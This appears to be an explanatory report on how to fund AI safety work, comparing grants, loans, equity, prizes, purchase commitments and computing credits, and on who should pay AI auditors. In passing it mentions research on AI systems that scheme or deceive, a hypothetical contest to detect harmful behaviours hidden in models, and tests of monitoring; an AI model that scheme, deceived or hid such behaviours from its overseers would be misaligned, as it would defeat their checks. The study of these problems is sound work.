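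Debt also makes it harder to abandon a bad idea. If a method isn't working, a team with a grant can tell its funder and ask to try another, but a team that has to repay a loan by selling that method has a reason to keep going and to describe its results optimistically.

An evaluation charity with debts would also need customers, and those most able to pay are the AI developers whose models it tests. To raise $616,000 a year, it might sell them private tests, which would leave its staff less time for tests it could publish. It could also become reluctant to offend its customers, a problem discussed in the section on who should pay evaluators and auditors.

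These arguments are strongest when the alternative to a loan is a grant of the same size. But a funder with a fixed budget is choosing between a larger loan and a smaller grant. If the borrower is certain to repay, an interest-free loan of $5 million costs the funder about as much as a grant of $1.14 million. A company that expects good sales in three years may well prefer the loan. The evaluation charity should probably take the grant, unless it knows how it would repay $5 million.

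### What happened when companies received grants and loans

Huergo and Moreno compared loans and subsidies among 4,407 Spanish companies between 2002 and 2005. The loans were interest-free, covered up to 60% of a project's budget and ran for up to ten years. They matched each supported company with a similar one that had received no support. Supported companies were more likely to do research of their own, by 7.5 percentage points for loans, 17.3 for national subsidies and 24.1 for European subsidies.

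Part of the apparently strong advantage of grants in these figures comes from how the data measure research. Every company with a subsidy was doing its own research, since receiving a research subsidy meant having research to spend it on, compared with 88% of companies with loans. A second statistical model reversed the order. A one-point rise in a company's chance of getting a loan raised its chance of doing research by 1.3 points, compared with 1.0 for national subsidies and 0.6 for European ones. But under both methods, subsidies had a larger effect than loans on how much companies spent on research.

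The data also didn't include the size of each award, so the study can't show which form achieved more per euro. If the loans had been the same size as the subsidies and had a grant element of 23%, they would have cost the government about a quarter as much. Based on the matching results, they would have had between 30% and 45% of the effect, so they could have been the better use of money. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a larger effect per award doesn't prove that grants are the better use of money.

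Hottenrott and Richstein studied younger companies, which are in some ways more like a new safety organisation. They used survey data on German start-ups founded between 2005 and 2012 in high-technology and knowledge-intensive industries. They matched start-ups that had received support with others that had a similar chance of receiving it and were in the same industry, part of Germany and founding cohort.

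Grants raised spending on research and the number of research staff. Loans had no detectable effect on either, but they raised employment, the following year's revenue, and investment in physical assets such as equipment. Within about three years, 53% of start-ups with grants had introduced a new product or process, compared with 48% of the start-ups matched to them.

Start-ups that received both did better still. Of these, 64% innovated, compared with 50% of similar start-ups that received only a grant. Hottenrott and Richstein suggest that grants paid for the research and loans paid for the equipment to turn it into something to sell. But founders who obtain both may also be more ambitious or better organised in ways the survey didn't record. The data again lacked the size of each award, and the loans may often have been larger. The best-known grant programme typically paid €70,000 to €80,000,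 while the loans were usually capped at €100,000 or €500,000.

The grant recipients were also slightly more likely to go bankrupt, at 13.8% compared with 10.5% of their matches. The authors think funding agencies may have chosen start-ups that were riskier in ways the data didn't capture. A funder who wants to support uncertain work should expect some recipients to fail.

Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) provides stronger evidence that grants work, though it doesn't compare them with loans. Howell studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants, so she could compare companies just above the cut-off for an award with those just below it, which should have been very similar. An early award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. According to Hottenrott and Richstein, the companies attracted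 this investment after getting past the prototype stage, where many projects fail.

All three studies concern companies that hoped to sell something, so their results on revenue and venture capital have little bearing on a charity that publishes everything. The finding most likely to carry over is that grants paid for researchers while loans paid for equipment, because the reason for it doesn't depend on profit. If a project fails, the borrower can sell a machine but can't recover a year of wages. The finding may understate the problem with lending to a charity, because even a struggling start-up has some prospect of repaying a loan from future sales.

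### Buildings and computers

Universities often borrow to build. In June 2025 the Nordic Investment Bank set up a ten-year, €40 million credit facility for the University of Tartu in Estonia to fund new premises for four science and technology institutes and the renovation of two other buildings, according to NIB's *University of Tartu* (2025). A loan suits a building because the building lasts for decades and keeps some resale value, and the university can repay from its regular income.

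If a building bought with a loan earns too little, donations may have to cover the interest. This happened to Lightcone Infrastructure, a charity close to AI safety that runs the discussion site LessWrong. Lightcone has a mortgage on Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley, California, where it rents out space for conferences and research programmes. In 2025 the campus earned about $3.2 million and cost about $3.6 million to run, including $1 million of mortgage interest. Without the interest it would have made a surplus of $600,000. Donations covered the $400,000 shortfall and another $1 million of interest that Lightcone had deferred from 2024.

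About $1.4 million of the $3.1 million in donations that Lightcone used that year therefore effectively went to interest, which doesn't reduce its debt. The mortgage may still have been a good decision, because it gave Lightcone the use of a campus that it might never have raised enough to buy outright, and rents cover most of the interest in an ordinary year. But the debt also creates a risk for its donors. In its appeal for 2026, Lightcone said that it would probably shut down and begin to sell the campus if it raised less than $1.4 million.

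Computing hardware is harder to borrow for because it loses value quickly. Suppose the evaluation charity spent its whole 4% loan on computers. After three years it would still owe $3.7 million. If the computers were worth $2 million, selling them would leave it $1.7 million in debt with nothing to run its tests on. A loan for hardware should therefore last no longer than the hardware will be useful. The charity could also rent computing by the hour, which costs more if use is heavy but leaves no debt if the project ends early.

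Commercial lenders finance computing on a huge scale when a rich company will be using it. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025) describes how Meta borrowed for a data centre through a separate entity, which keeps the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. Even with Meta behind it, the debt yielded 6.58% when it was issued, closer to the rate on risky "junk" bonds. The charity has no such company behind it, and even at that rate its $5 million loan would cost it nearly $700,000 a year.

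### Bridging loans

A bridging loan covers a borrower's costs until it receives money that somebody already owes it. Suppose a government signs an agreement to reimburse all of a safety charity's costs, but pays each bill three months late. If the charity spends $100,000 a month, the government will always owe it about $300,000. A charity with no savings couldn't start the work without a loan. Borrowing the $300,000 at 6% would cost $18,000 a year, and the charity could repay the loan from the final reimbursements.

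This is the easiest kind of loan for a research charity to justify, because repayment depends on the government accepting the charity's bills, not on the research succeeding. If the government rejected $50,000 of the bills, the charity would still owe the lender that amount but would have no government payment to cover it. The charity also needs to know who will pay the interest, since the grant agreement may not cover it.

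A charity that borrows against promised money needs the promise to be binding. If a charity had borrowed against the grant recommendation that the Survival and Flourishing Fund later withdrew, it would still have owed the lender the part of the grant that was never paid. If the donor pledges shares, their price may also fall before the donor can sell them.

A funder could often remove the need for a bridging loan by paying sooner. If the government in the example paid for three months' work in advance, it would lose only the return on $300,000 for the period, and the charity wouldn't have to spend time arranging a loan or pay interest on it. Lending makes more sense when the agency that owes the money can't change its payment rules and another funder is willing to lend. Because the loans are repaid within months, a small fund could help many charities in turn.

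### Companies that sell safety tools

A company that sells software for monitoring AI agents may be able to repay a loan from subscriptions, but banks might still refuse to lend to it. Hottenrott and Richstein explain that a bank earns nothing extra if a start-up does very well but may lose the whole loan if it fails, and that a young technology company has few assets to offer as security. A philanthropic lender that understands AI safety could judge the company better than a bank could, and could accept a lower return.

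The lender should still ask whether someone else would have provided the money. If venture capitalists were ready to invest, a cheap loan mostly benefits the company's owners. A cheap loan is easier to justify for a product that makes modest profits and prevents a lot of harm to people who aren't its customers. A company might also reasonably receive a loan for the equipment it needs to serve its subscribers and a grant for research it agrees to publish.

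### Lending to governments

A state can repay a loan from taxes, so it can borrow for an evaluation institute that never earns anything. But Blomquist and colleagues pointed out that much of the protection from one country's safety work goes to people in other countries. A poor country that borrowed for the work would repay the whole cost of something that mostly benefited other countries, which is a reason for those countries to offer a grant.

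The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, considers how to pay for AI capacity in countries that lack it. The report is mainly about computing, data and skills for using AI, but the minimum capacity it describes would also help officials to write rules and take part in setting standards. It uses "financing" for every kind of money, including loans, and "funding" only for money that nobody has to repay. The options differ in who would repay:

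| Option | Who would repay |
|---|---|
| Grants from a new Global Fund for AI | Nobody |
| Voluntary contributions to the fund from technology companies, such as 0.01–0.05% of the value of their transactions | Nobody |
| Development-bank loans alongside the fund | The borrowing country |
| AI development bonds | Donors, from money they have pledged |
| Cancelling a country's debt if it spends an equivalent sum on AI | Nobody, but the country must make the investment |
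| Grants that attract private investment in local AI companies | The companies, from their revenue |

The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that build leading models. It concludes that returns in the lowest two tiers are often too low to attract enough private investment, so domestic revenue, aid or philanthropy may be the best initial funding. It proposes a fund with an initial $1–3 billion to help a group of countries move up from the lowest tier over two to four years. Development loans become more realistic as a country advances, and the top tier often relies on private investment and debt. The countries with the least capacity would therefore mostly receive grants, for much the same reason as a charity with no revenue.

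The bonds would be modeled on a scheme that raises money for Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccination. Donor governments make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi gets the proceeds immediately. The donors' later payments go to the bondholders. Unlike with an ordinary loan to a poor country, neither Gavi nor the countries receiving vaccines had to earn anything to repay the investors. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years, according to the United Nations report.

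Such a scheme could in principle also pay for AI safety work sooner, if donors committed to payments years ahead. It would not increase the total that donors give, and part of their later payments would go to interest. It would also be hard to reverse if the field's needs changed.

The General Assembly had asked for the report so that it could consider the options. The United Nations' tracker page for that request, *Objective 5.9*, lists only one milestone, the submission of the report, and marks it as complete. Submitting a report doesn't commit anyone to pay, and the page doesn't cover what the Assembly decided afterwards, so it doesn't show whether governments have taken up any of the options.

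Economists have long debated whether development aid should be given as grants or loans. In *Grants versus Loans for Development Banks* (2005), Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued that institutions such as the World Bank should rely more on grants, because private capital markets had developed enough to weaken the original case for official lending. This argument applies best to countries that can borrow privately. Those that can't may still want official loans, but they are also more likely to have trouble repaying them.

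One argument for loans is that grants may weaken a government's effort to collect taxes, whereas a government that has to repay a loan knows it will need revenue. In *Foreign Aid and Revenue Response* (2003), Sanjeev Gupta and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund found that concessional loans were associated with higher tax revenue, and grants with lower revenue, across 107 countries between 1970 and 2000. The average effect of grants was modest, but in very corrupt countries the fall in revenue cancelled out the whole grant. In *Aid and Tax Revenue* (2011), Paul Clist and Oliver Morrissey examined 82 developing countries up to 2005 and found no robust evidence that grants reduce tax effort. Even a clear correlation would not prove that grants reduce revenue, because a government whose revenue collapses in a crisis may receive more grants as a result.

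For a charity, the nearest equivalent to tax effort is fundraising. A charity with a large grant might look less hard for other donors, while one with a loan would have to keep looking. But fundraising takes time away from research, so doing more of it is not clearly a benefit. The tax studies therefore give little reason to prefer loans for AI safety charities.

### Choosing between them

Before agreeing to lend, a funder can decide most cases by identifying where the repayment would come from. That money should be likely to arrive even if the research fails, and it should not be money that would otherwise have paid for other safety work.

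| Work | Likely source of repayment | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research or a published benchmark | None | Grant |
| Independent evaluation with published results | Later donations, or fees from the developers under test | Grant |
| Writing audit standards and training auditors | None at first | Grant |
| A building | Rent or resale | Loan that expected rents can service, with a grant for the rest |
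| Computing hardware | Signed contracts with users, or resale | Short loan if contracts cover the payments, otherwise a grant or rented computing |
| Work that a funder has agreed to reimburse | A binding agreement | Bridging loan, if the funder won't pay in advance |
| A safety product | Sales | Loan for equipment and growth, grant for research to be published |
| A national institute in a rich country | Taxes | The country's own budget or borrowing |
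| A national institute in a poor country | Taxes, but with many competing needs | Grant, especially where other countries benefit |

Some projects fall between these rows, such as research with a small chance of producing a valuable product. A funder may want repayment only if the product succeeds, but an ordinary loan must be repaid either way.

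## What lies between a grant and a loan?

A funder who wants repayment only if a project succeeds can make a recoverable grant, one of several instruments that combine features of grants, loans and purchases. These instruments differ in when money changes hands, who bears the loss if the work fails, what triggers a repayment or reward, and what someone must measure to confirm that trigger.

### Recoverable grants

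The funder pays a recoverable grant at the start and bears the loss if the project fails. If the project earns more than an agreed amount, the recipient pays some or all of the money back, usually without interest.

If success for the earlier $1 million project means selling a product and repaying the full sum after five years, its one-in-five chance of success gives an expected repayment of $200,000. At a 5% discount rate, that has a present value of about $157,000, so the grant element is about 84%.

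A funder who wanted to break even across many such projects would need $5 million from each success, or nearly $6.4 million after allowing for the five-year wait. At that price, owning part of the company would probably make more sense.

The two sides also have to agree on what counts as earning. A team can easily reduce its profit by raising its own salaries or charging another project's rent to this one. Sales are harder to hide, so the agreement might ask for 5% of the product's sales until the recipient has repaid $1 million, which would take $20 million in sales. Somebody must then check the accounts for years after the research has ended. On a $50,000 grant with the same odds, the expected repayment is $10,000, and the checking could easily cost more than that.

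A charge on sales gives researchers a small reason to release their method for free, because then they owe nothing, and a safety funder should welcome that. But a funder who comes to rely on repayments may start to prefer projects that produce something to sell over the public goods that needed a subsidy.

### Program-related investments

A program-related investment is a loan or equity stake that a US foundation makes mainly to further its charitable purpose, not to make a profit. In *A grant isn't always the right tool*, Anderson and Brown (2026) argue for these investments, which only a small fraction of foundations use.

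The term comes from tax law. Section 4944 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes private foundations on investments that jeopardise their charitable work, starting at 10% of the amount for each year. A cheap loan to a young company with no profits could easily look like one of these. The section exempts an investment that passes all of these tests:

- Its primary purpose is charitable.
- Producing income or a rise in value is not a significant purpose.
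- Influencing legislation or elections is not a purpose at all.

To apply the second test under the regulations, one considers whether someone investing only for profit would have been likely to accept the same terms. A foundation's 2% loan to a maker of AI monitoring software would probably pass if no bank would lend to the company. A foundation that bought shares at the same price as a venture capital fund would need to justify the investment more fully, although a large profit later doesn't by itself prove that profit was a significant purpose. The last test could exclude some AI safety work, because several organisations in the field both do research and campaign for regulation.

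The foundation invests the money at the start and bears the loss if the recipient can't repay. The trigger for repayment depends on whether the investment is a loan or equity. The foundation must follow the finances and confirm that the investment still serves its charitable purpose. If the recipient is a company, the foundation must also obtain reports on how it spent the money.

The tax treatment makes program-related investments more attractive to foundations than ordinary loans. A foundation can count such an investment towards the 5% of its endowment that it must distribute each year. If the borrower later repays $1 million, the foundation must distribute an additional $1 million, so it can't keep the repayment in its endowment. But the tax treatment doesn't give the borrower any income, so a charity that publishes everything would struggle to repay a program-related loan for the same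 reasons it would struggle to repay any other loan.

### Equity in safety companies

A funder who buys equity also pays at the start and bears any loss, and gains only when someone buys the shares or the company pays a dividend. The funder and the company have to agree on what the company is worth. If a funder pays $2 million for a tenth of a company that later sells for $100 million, it receives $10 million, assuming the company has issued no more shares. The founders owe no fixed debt, but they take on a part-owner who benefits if the company grows, and pursuing growth may mean favouring private work for customers over published research.

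A funder can also give a company a plain grant. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $315,000 for Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, and $338,000 for Ulyssean, which makes verification and security tools. Both are public benefit corporations, companies whose charters commit them to a social purpose as well as to their shareholders. The fund describes the money as support for particular kinds of work, and lists no return to the donors if the companies become valuable.

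Coefficient Giving instead donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Its statement of 22 October 2026 covers AI and biosecurity companies, and by default Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, will keep no stake in them either. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that some of the most important safety work happens at for-profit companies, and that investing lets Coefficient support them at scale while returning some of the value to philanthropy. According to Manifund, Coefficient may invest several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027, but it will still give most of its support as grants.

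Giving its shares away removes a direct conflict of interest for Coefficient. Suppose it owned part of a company that sells AI monitoring and also funded a campaign to make monitoring compulsory. If the campaign succeeded, Coefficient's shares would rise in value. If it had given the shares to a charity with no role in AI policy, the charity would receive that gain instead.

Some of the gain could still come back indirectly, because Coefficient is also a major donor to the same charity. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced in August that it was providing $212 million of a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announces a further $2 billion for malaria grants chosen by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. If the donated shares raised $100 million and Coefficient then gave $60 million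 less for bed nets, it would have $60 million more for its other causes. Nobody at Coefficient would get richer, and the size of the malaria commitments makes a cut look unlikely for now. But Coefficient is completely separated from the gain only if it ignores the shares when it decides how much else to give.

The arrangement also covers only Coefficient's own investments. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple moved that stake, later valued at an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. They can't spend the proceeds on themselves, but their philanthropy still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

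Future donors may create a bigger conflict of interest than present shareholdings. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely recipient of much of the new AI wealth. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. That share was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL.com's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). A funder hoping to advise on part of that sum has a reason not to offend the co-founders, whatever it does with its own shares. The Next Web argues more broadly that safety money ultimately comes from the same few companies, whether through founders, employees or corporate budgets.

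Donating the equity also leaves less money for AI safety. An investor who kept the $10 million from the earlier example could fund five more $2 million projects. Under Coefficient's policy, that money buys bed nets instead. Bed nets may well be the better use, but the safety budget never gets its original $2 million back, just as it wouldn't with a grant. The malaria charity also expects no cash from the gift for some time.

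### Prizes and retroactive funding

A prize pays only for success, so the judge has to recognise the result but doesn't need to know how the winner spent any money. The funder has no budget to approve and no receipts to inspect. A prize also avoids the problem Hitch saw in aircraft procurement, because the judge evaluates a working prototype rather than an optimistic design on paper.

Retroactive funding is similar, but the funder looks for good work that already exists and pays the people who did it, so it doesn't have to announce the task beforehand. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a programme of Lightcone Infrastructure, awarded its $75,000 in prizes this way. It also gave $132,000 in ordinary grants to eight of more than 100 applicants, so awards for past work made up just over a third of the total.

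A retroactive award can't cause the work it pays for, but it can help winners continue and encourage other people to start if they expect similar awards later. The Corrigibility Research Fund hopes to pay more than $60,000 in December 2026, but researchers can't take on expenses such as a lease based on money that isn't guaranteed. A funder who wanted to influence what people work on would need to commit to a budget and a schedule, and keep to them long enough for researchers to trust the commitment.

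Researchers also need something to live on before the judges decide. Suppose a team spends $25,000 a month for a year in pursuit of a $500,000 prize and has a 40% chance of winning. Its expected winnings are $200,000 and its costs are $300,000, so it should stay out. More generally, the prize must be at least

prize = C / p

where C is the cost of trying and p is the chance of winning. Here that comes to $750,000, before any interest or reward for taking the risk. And even at $750,000 the team has a 60% chance of ending the year $300,000 worse off.

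A bridging loan would not solve this. In the earlier case, the borrower was waiting for money a government already owed it, but nobody owes a contestant anything until it wins, so the lender would be betting on the research. An investor who could judge a team's chances might pay its wages in return for a share of the prize. Otherwise the contestants will mostly be people who already have salaries, which in AI safety means staff at universities and large companies. Independent researchers, whom many safety funders particularly want to support, are the least able to take part.

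SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks, awarded $250,000 to eight of nearly 100 submissions, including three first prizes of $50,000, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. That is about $2,500 per entry, far less than the cost of building a serious benchmark. Many teams had probably built theirs for other reasons, while someone else paid their wages, and entered because it took little extra effort. The prize may still have steered them towards more useful benchmarks, but it clearly didn't pay for most of the work.

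### Results that a judge can recognise

Benchmarks suit a prize fairly well because the judges can examine finished work. SafeBench's panel considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. The second criterion required a prediction, so the judges were partly guessing even with finished work to examine.

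Prizes are harder to design for alignment research. *AI safety prizes*, an online forum post, is pessimistic about specifying a solution to the alignment problem, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. It discusses a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars that would pay out only if a diverse panel of researchers agreed that someone had solved alignment. But progress will probably come in many small steps, and a single prize at the end would reward few of them. Regular prizes for the best papers would reward more of these steps, but judging papers is subjective and takes time from experts who could be doing research.

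A funder can sometimes create a clear target. It might train 50 models, hide a harmful behaviour in half of them, and offer $1 million for a method that identifies at least 23 of the 25 with no more than two false alarms. Any judge could score the entries. But contestants would optimise their methods to find the kind of behaviour the funder had hidden, which may be easier to find than one that arose by accident during training. A winning method might therefore miss the accidental kind.

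The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize for "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections between AI laboratories avoids some of this difficulty by rewarding an event. Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other funders put in two dollars for each additional dollar of his. The prize therefore ranges from $5 million to $20 million, with $10 million of the maximum coming from other funders.

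A judge can easily confirm that an inspection took place, but whether it was thorough is much harder to judge, so a prize for initiating inspections could go to a superficial one. The Fund offers to vet plans in advance, so it can reject a weak design before anyone has spent much on it. It will also consider grants for planned inspections, so organisers need not finance everything themselves.

The large laboratories have plenty of working capital, so the sum is small to them. A company worth over a trillion dollars is unlikely to let a rival's engineers examine its security for $20 million. The money could matter much more to an outside group that brings two laboratories together, or to employees who need a reason to propose the idea to their managers.

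### Advance purchase commitments

In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy a product at a set price from anyone who can supply it to an agreed standard. The funder pays on delivery, so the supplier bears the cost of failure. The best-known example is a $1.5 billion commitment that five governments and the Gates Foundation launched in 2009 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Manufacturers already had suitable vaccines in late development, so the commitment mainly encouraged them to build enough capacity.

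In AI safety, a funder might commit $10 million to buy 200 published evaluations at $50,000 each. Suppose an evaluator needs $1 million to hire staff and set up secure computers, and each evaluation then costs it $35,000. It makes $15,000 on each one, so it recovers its investment after 67. If it expects to win half the orders, it can go ahead. A lender can assess that plan more easily than a research team's chance at a prize.

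This works only where people already know roughly how to do the job. The agreement has to define an acceptable evaluation precisely enough that the funder can reject a careless one, but loosely enough that evaluators can change their tests when new models make the old ones obsolete. Because evaluators make more money by spending less on each evaluation, somebody has to check the quality of the work as well as count the reports.

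Anyone who works now for payment later also depends on the funder still having the money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI companies, and asks how likely the leading ones are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on a draft asked Claude, which put the chance at 10%, though the commenter would have guessed higher. These are only impressions, but a funder can easily deal with the risk by moving the money into a separate account when it announces the prize or commitment.

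### Computing credits

Some donors give research resources instead of money. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting AI models through further training. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Possible projects include safeguards that survive attempts to train them away and filters that remove hazardous material from training data.

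Credits resemble a restricted grant. Recipients get them in advance and owe nothing if the research fails. The provider can measure consumption automatically, and its logs may serve as evidence of how the recipient used the award. But credits don't pay wages, so a team needs other income to live on.

The stated value of donated computing credits is normally the price a customer would pay, which can differ greatly from what the donor gives up. Suppose a provider spends 40 cents on electricity, equipment and staff for every dollar it charges. Supplying $50,000 of credits then costs it $20,000. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, the extra cost is little more than the electricity, perhaps $5,000. If paying customers are waiting for the same machines, the provider gives up nearly the full $50,000 in sales. Unused credits cost it almost nothing, although they may still appear in the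 announced total.

The credits can also be worth a different amount to the recipient. A team that had planned to spend $50,000 on the same service saves that much cash and can use it to hire someone. A team that would have spent only $15,000 may use the rest of the credits for extra experiments of modest value. A funder comparing offers should therefore ask the team how much cash it would accept in place of the credits. Any part of Nvidia's October 2026 commitment to UK research that consists of computing or hardware could likewise cost Nvidia much less than its list price, or be worth much less to a laboratory that lacks the engineers to use it.

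Providers may also gain from giving credits. Researchers who learn Tinker may later buy it, and Thinking Machines had recently released its own open-weight models, so it stands to benefit from better safeguards for them. The research is no less useful to everyone else, but some of the credits' stated value is closer to marketing or product development than to a gift, so adding credits to cash overstates how much donors have given.

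### Matching the instrument to the work

A project can combine several of these instruments, and usually needs at least one that pays before the work is finished.

| Work | Main instrument | Useful additions | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Grant paid in advance | Computing credits; retroactive awards; a repayment clause if a product might result | A prize alone, because few teams can wait for payment |
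| Standing evaluation teams | Grant for general running costs | Advance commitment to buy published evaluations | Prizes, because wages fall due every month |
| Shared infrastructure, such as secure test facilities | Grant, or a program-related loan if users will pay fees | Donated hardware or computing time | Retroactive awards, because the largest costs come first |
| Saleable tools | Equity or another program-related investment | Recoverable grant for the riskiest research; advance purchase commitment | Plain grant, if private investors would have paid |

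## Who should pay evaluators and auditors?

Whichever instrument a funder chooses, evaluators and auditors need to be free to reach conclusions the payer dislikes, a freedom most researchers don't need. In financial auditing and much other auditing, the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor. The weakness of this auditee-pays model is that the company can pick the auditor most likely to pass it.

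### How the choice of auditor affects the result

Suppose an AI developer wants an audit of how it monitors its AI agents, and three firms could do the work. Given the same evidence, the strictest firm would pass the developer 30% of the time, the next 50% and the most lenient 80%. If someone else picked the auditor at random, the developer would have a 53% chance of passing. If the developer chose, it could pick the most lenient firm and have an 80% chance, even though all three firms are honest. Over time, the strictest firm would also lose business.

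Payment adds a reason to be lenient. Let G be the future income that an auditor protects by giving a favourable report, q the chance that somebody discovers that the report is wrong, and L what the auditor would then lose. An auditor who cared only about money would shade the report if

G > q × L

An auditor who charges a client $2 million a year and hopes to keep it for five more years stands to lose $10 million in fees. If being caught going easy on the client would cost the auditor $30 million, and the chance of being caught is one in ten, the expected loss is only $3 million. Most auditors also care about doing the job properly, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that bias towards a client can be unconscious. Their example is financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competing for contracts drifted into "rubber stamping".

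AI has already had a milder case. In 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, built FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, with money from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Epoch couldn't disclose the arrangement until December, when OpenAI announced a model with a record score on the test. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, but some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying for them, and neither did people who had been reading about the benchmark for weeks.

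### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix the auditee-pays model comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state's pollution regulator required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the existing ones.

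The new rules changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

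Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in their chimney smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants measured. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator could order them to close.

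Because the researchers introduced the rules as a package, the experiment can't show how much each rule contributed. In the second year, they also gave accuracy pay to every auditor under the new rules, so that part had no randomised comparison. Still, the package made auditors more honest and the air cleaner. No one has shown as much for a payment model in AI. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

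### What AI auditing could copy

Random assignment and the central pool reduce G in the inequality, because a favourable report no longer wins the auditor more work. Repeat checks raise q, the chance of discovery, and paying for accuracy raises L.

An AI scheme could copy the central pool almost unchanged, since paying an auditor a fixed fee doesn't require measuring anything. Random assignment is also possible in principle, but there are few auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI, and their organisations specialise. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. A lottery for an audit of biological safeguards might have only two candidates. A scheme could let an independent body choose the auditor until enough firms qualify for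 a lottery. Developers could reasonably ask to exclude an auditor with poor security, but they should have to object before the draw, when they don't yet know which auditor they will get.

Repeat checks depend much more on having a quantity to measure. A second team could rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. It could also plant 100 fake incidents in a developer's systems and count how many the monitoring catches. If the auditor had reported 95 and the second team found 60, the two teams would need to explain the difference.

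The most important claims in an AI safety report are often judgments, such as that the risk of catastrophe from a model is very low. No instrument measures that risk, and two honest auditors can disagree about it. A checker could still confirm that the auditor saw the evidence it cites, interviewed the right people and reported the failures it found. Paying auditors for the accuracy of their judgments would be unwise, because they would earn most by guessing what the checker thinks. Even if accuracy pay covered only the measurable parts of the report, auditors might neglect the rest.

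The factories also cleaned up because a regulator read the reports and had the power to act on them. Truthful audits of AI developers would have less effect if nobody could act on bad findings. Publishing the results would help, since customers, insurers and legislators could then respond.

### Six possible payers

Philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund AI assessment, according to Brundage and colleagues, who list several alternatives. The table adds a good precedent from outside AI where one exists.

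| Payer | Incentive | Main weakness | Working precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer under audit | To pass, and to reassure customers | Chooses and rewards the auditor | Audits of company accounts |
| Philanthropy | To reduce harm to the public | Depends on a few donors, and can't compel access | METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI agents |
| Insurers | To predict the claims they will have to pay | Care only about losses they cover | Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American crash-tester of cars |
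| Regulators | To enforce the law | Political pressure, and trouble matching industry pay | Examiners stationed inside large American banks |
| Downstream users | To avoid buying an unsafe product | Can free-ride on each other | Consumer Reports, whose members pay for product tests |
| An industry levy | None of its own, since the law sets the charge | The industry may try to control the budget | Fees on listed companies for the US board that oversees their auditors |

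Financial auditing shows how far rules can improve the auditee-pays model without replacing it. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron in other fees than from the audit. After the collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays. Brundage and colleagues want similar protections for AI, including disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry.

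Insurers could be good funders of evaluations and audits because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. The car insurers behind the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety pay for crash tests and publish the results, and a manufacturer can't buy a better rating. But car insurers can learn from millions of claims, while AI insurers have few. An AI insurer also has no financial reason to investigate a catastrophe that its policies exclude, or one so large that it would bankrupt the insurer anyway.

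Downstream users, such as hospitals and banks, would want to know about faults that could hurt them, but a published audit is a public good, so each could wait for another to commission it. Credit rating agencies faced a similar problem. They originally sold ratings to investors in printed manuals, but around 1970 they began to charge the companies they rated. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy to share a rating without paying. Charging those companies gave the agencies a conflict of interest that helped to inflate ratings before 2008.

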